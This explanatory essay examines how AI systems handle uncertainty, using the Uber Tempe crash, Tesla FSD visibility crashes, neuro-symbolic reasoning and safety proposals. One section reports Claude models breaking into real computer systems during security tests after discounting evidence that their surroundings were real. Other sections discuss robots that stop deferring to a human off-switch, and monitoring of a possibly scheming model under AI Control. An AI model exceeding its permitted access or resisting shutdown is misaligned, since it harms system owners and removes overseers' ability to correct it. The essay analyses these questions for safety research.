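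The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from the label and from earlier positions. An object labeled as a vehicle, for example, would probably continue along its lane. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It treated anything labeled "other" as standing still, because it could not predict where an unknown object was heading.

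| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
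| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash. She was walking steadily from left to right, and the lidar kept measuring her position. But each time the software relabeled her, it was left with a single position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed. A method such as the Kalman filter can estimate an object's motion from its successive positions without knowing what the object is.

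The changing labels were evidence of uncertainty, because software that labels the same object a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within three seconds probably can't identify it. This uncertainty was implicit in the varied outputs, and no later step extracted it. The rule for unknown objects also replaced uncertainty with a definite prediction. "Other" meant that the object's path was unknown, but the planner treated the object as standing still.

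By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop within the software's braking limits. The software could brake at up to 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity and had to build up to that gradually. Under those limits, a car going 44 mph needs about 135 feet to stop, so it had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 75 feet away.

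Then the software held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision without exceeding its limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so 0.2 seconds before hitting the pedestrian, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

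Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, but its software could have responded to uncertainty by braking gently instead of making an emergency stop. If the car had begun braking at 0.2 g when it was 3.9 seconds from impact, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later, at about 23 mph. Suppose a fatal collision is 100,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown. Slowing down is then worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a fatal collision by more than 1 in 100,000. A planner can't make that comparison if it receives only the most likely label.

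The NTSB mainly blamed the operator rather than the software, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to supervise its operators.

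Handling the uncertainty among the four labels better might not have been enough either. The software had no built-in expectation that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only from the motion of an object it kept labeling "pedestrian", and it never gave this woman that label. MYCIN had a similar gap, since it could compare the evidence for different bacteria but had no variable for death. Uber could have foreseen the gap in its software, because its operators encountered jaywalkers on the road and trained for them.

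Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, and the new version also labeled the pedestrian correctly, so the result can't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

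### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The sensors were working at Tempe, but a car can also become unsafe when its sensors deteriorate and its software does not detect the change. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver, relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect conditions, such as glare or dust, that degrade the cameras' view. Such software can make uncertainty about the whole scene explicit by warning the driver.

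The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 whether the detector works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led Tesla to report too few such crashes.

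In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the agency was also looking into six other crashes that might be related.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks how the software identifies an obscured view, for example through confidence scores, and which conditions it can't recognize. It also asks how long the software takes to recognize the problem, alert the driver and hand over control. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet per second, so if recognition and the alert take one second each and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels more than 330 feet before the driver brakes. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's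 view was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight of the questions, but kept the original August 12 deadline for the question about delays. The inquiry has so far raised concerns but has not found the cars defective. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes the inquiry as still under way and opens with a crash on October 13, 2026, in which a Tesla struck a parked police car. The driver reportedly told investigators about being asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

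### Passing probabilities to a logic program

A car's planner could receive probabilities instead of a single label. Suppose it received 0.4 for "vehicle", 0.3 for "bicycle" and 0.3 for "unknown", and the chances of such objects entering the car's lane were 2%, 10% and 30% respectively. The overall chance of the object entering the lane would be 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 13%. A planner that used only the most likely label, "vehicle", would estimate 2%.

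Researchers have built general tools for this kind of calculation by combining symbolic and statistical AI. A neural network reads the input and gives probabilities for named propositions, and a logic program calculates what follows from them. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known system of this type and tested it on adding handwritten digits.

Suppose a network reads one digit as a 3 with probability 0.8 or an 8 with probability 0.2, and another as a 4 with probability 0.9 or a 9 with probability 0.1. If the two readings are independent, there are four possibilities:

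| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 17 |

The sum is 12 with probability 0.08 + 0.18, or 0.26. A program that keeps only the most probable reading of each digit before adding would report 7, without indicating that another answer was possible.

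Keeping the alternatives also lets later evidence correct the reading. If a clerk knows that the sum has two digits, only 12 and 17 remain, and the probability of 12 rises to 0.26/0.28, or about 93%. If the clerk knows that the sum is 12, the probability that the first digit is an 8 rises from 20%, based on the network alone, to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

The same calculation can train the network without labels for individual digits. If the only label is "the sum is 12", the target for "8" is the posterior of 0.69 instead of the usual 1 or 0, so training pushes the raw score for "8" up by 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues trained digit readers this way, using pairs of images labeled only with their sums.

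The result depends on assumptions that aren't visible in the network's outputs, such as the independence of the two readings. Suppose the same person wrote both digits, and the second is a 9 only if the first is an 8. The network could still give the same probabilities for each digit separately, but the digits could add up to 12 only if they were 8 and 4, so the probability of 12 would be 0.10 instead of 0.26. A belief network could represent the handwriting as a common cause, if someone included it in the model.

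Training on sums can also teach a network the wrong digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyzes such "reasoning shortcuts". For example, if every training pair contains one 3 and one 4, a network that reads each 3 as a 4 and each 4 as a 3 gets all the sums right. The mistake appears only with pairs such as two 3s, which the network adds up to 8. High confidence in the sum therefore doesn't prove that a proposition such as "this digit is a 3" means what it appears to mean.

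### A robot that looks again

Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, tested a related idea on simulated robot arms that stack objects. A neural network used camera images to estimate the probability of statements such as "the cup is on the box". If the planner's confidence was below a threshold, the robot took a closer look or pushed an obstacle aside before stacking anything.

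In a task with five household objects, the full system succeeded in 88% of 50 trials. A competing system, which turned its network's readings into definite facts before planning, succeeded in 70%. The 18-point gap overstates what the probabilities contributed, because the competitor also used a different network, built for answering questions about pictures, and could not take another look.

Comparing Wu and Yu's system with and without its information-gathering actions is more informative. Without them, it succeeded in 78% of trials, or five fewer successes in 50 than with them. Looking again plausibly helped, but a gap of this size could easily be luck if the trials were independent. The choice of threshold mattered about as much. Success was highest at a threshold of 0.6 and fell to 78% both at 0.5, which lets the robot act on poorer information, and at 0.9, which makes it keep looking.

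Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Two reference systems each had a conventional planner and perfect knowledge of the scene, yet one succeeded in 86% of trials and the other in 94%. When the network classified one object as being on another, the relation that matters most for stacking, it was right only 48% of the time. All the tests took place in simulation, where a grasp always worked if the geometry allowed it. Wu and Yu warn that confidence levels calibrated on synthetic images may be wrong for real cameras.

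### Software agents that took reality for a test

Software agents can also be wrong about their situation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

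Discounting evidence when forming beliefs is a different fault from acting recklessly on them. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the systems around it are real, then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, and the probability rises to about 17%. If breaking into them is worth +1 in a simulation and −50 in reality, the expected value falls from about 0.5 to about −7.6, so the model should stop.

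A model that ignores the evidence keeps its estimate at 1% and continues. A model that updates correctly can also continue if it treats harm to a real system as minor. If it scores that harm at −2 instead of −50, breaking in still has an expected value of about 0.5 after the update. The two models behave identically, but better calibration would help only the first, because the second already handles uncertainty correctly and needs different priorities.

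Other explanations are possible. Training that rewards finished tasks may have taught the models to keep going without weighing the alternatives. The reasoning a model writes down may not determine its action. Being told that a test is a simulation is normally good evidence that it is one, so a high initial confidence was sensible. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask a model for the probability that its surroundings are real, then vary the potential harm while keeping the evidence the same. If the stated probability is reasonable but the action never changes with the potential harm, the fault is probably in how the model chooses its action.

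### Letting a person decide

Several proposals would base safety on explicit uncertainty. An early one, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), examines when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

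Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If a reliable person will switch the robot off whenever the action is harmful, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4.8 by not disabling its off switch, because the person has information that it lacks. A robot certain of the +10 would gain nothing by waiting.

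The advantage shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 12\,e = 6 - 10.8e$$

Waiting beats acting immediately as long as the person is wrong less than 44% of the time. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1$e$, where $e$ is the person's error rate. The robot then does better to act without waiting if the person is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recognized this tradeoff between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors.

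If the person never intervenes, waiting is worth 1.2, the same as acting. At Tempe, Uber's software relied on its operator to intervene, but the operator wasn't watching, and the software gave no alert when it began its one-second wait.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) raised a deeper objection, that the argument fails if the designers get the robot's assumptions wrong. Suppose they give it a list of things people might want, and what people actually want isn't on it. With enough evidence, the robot may become nearly certain of the best option on the list. An order to switch off then looks like a human error, and the robot no longer has a reason to obey. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has similarly argued, under the name "fully updated deference", that once a robot has learned everything it can from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer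 to them.

Making the list broad and the robot slow to become certain helps, but safety then depends on doubt that the robot's learning tends to remove. This approach also doesn't protect against errors that nobody thought to list.

### An AI that only predicts

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed using explicit uncertainty in a system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm:

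$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, D) = \sum_{T} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the data and each $T$ is a theory. The guardrail blocks the action if the result is above a threshold that people have chosen.

Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.9 puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, and one with a posterior of 0.1 puts it at 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the action. A guardrail that used only the more probable theory would allow it. Averaging gave an ensemble the same advantage on unfamiliar images. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a more cautious rule, which uses a theory that is still plausible but predicts more harm. In the example, that rule could use the 20% estimate. It would miss fewer dangers but block many more harmless actions.

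Nobody can list every theory of the world and compute its posterior, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum over theories. Its estimates could be wrong but highly confident in unfamiliar situations, where the guardrail matters most. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. If it learns one from examples, it may learn something that merely accompanied harm, just as a digit reader can learn the wrong digits from correct sums.

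Other critics doubt that a pure predictor would stay one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that systems able to act will be more useful and more profitable than systems that only advise. Anyone could also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The guardrail proposal partly meets this objection because it assumes agents will exist and uses the predictor to check them. The agents' owners would still have to accept the delays and refusals.

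### Guarantees about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a proof of safety rather than only an estimate. Its framework has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets that definition in the model. The model can include probabilities, so the proof might show that the chance of a violation is below one in a million.

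Such a proof covers only what the model includes. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, an operator with a one-in-a-million guarantee can conclude only that the overall risk is below about 1%. A perfect proof about Uber's planner would not have protected the pedestrian in Tempe if the model had included only people crossing at crosswalks.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are not yet possible because the necessary models and data don't exist. Better proof-writing software would make a verifier easier to build but would not supply a model of how people behave in traffic.

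Supporters can answer that a guarantee doesn't have to cover the whole world. Engineers might prove that a car never exceeds a set speed when its cameras are impaired, or that a test computer has no connection to the internet. The second guarantee would have kept the Claude models out of real systems whatever they concluded about their surroundings. These guarantees are narrow, but people can check the assumptions behind them.

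### Trained abstention and outside checks

Some researchers expect simpler measures to be enough, such as training systems to decline when they are unsure. Language models have improved quickly at this on factual questions, without anyone listing theories of the world or specifying what the models are uncertain about. The approach also suits an agent that can safely pause and ask before it deletes a file.

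Abstaining when uncertain works less well for a moving car. The scoring rules for factual questions give a refusal 0 points, and switching off is worth 0 in the off-switch game. A driving system has no such neutral option, because a car travelling at 43 mph continues at that speed if the system does nothing. Slowing down, stopping in a traffic lane and handing control to a surprised driver all carry risks, so the designer has to compare them.

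The other measure is to have something else check the system. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studied how to use a capable model that might be deliberately writing harmful code. In some of its methods, a weaker but more trustworthy model rates how suspicious each piece of code is, and people inspect the most suspicious pieces. This works without access to the capable model's own uncertainty. It still requires explicit uncertainty, because the suspicion score is a number attached to a stated proposition, and people have to decide how high a score warrants inspection.

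The Tempe car came with Volvo's own emergency braking system, a check independent of Uber's software. Uber turned it off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. According to the NTSB, Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with the braking system on. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

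In that simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact. Uber's software had detected the emergency only slightly later, at 1.2 seconds. Most of the difference in outcome therefore probably came from Uber's system waiting to brake after it detected the emergency, while Volvo's braked at once.
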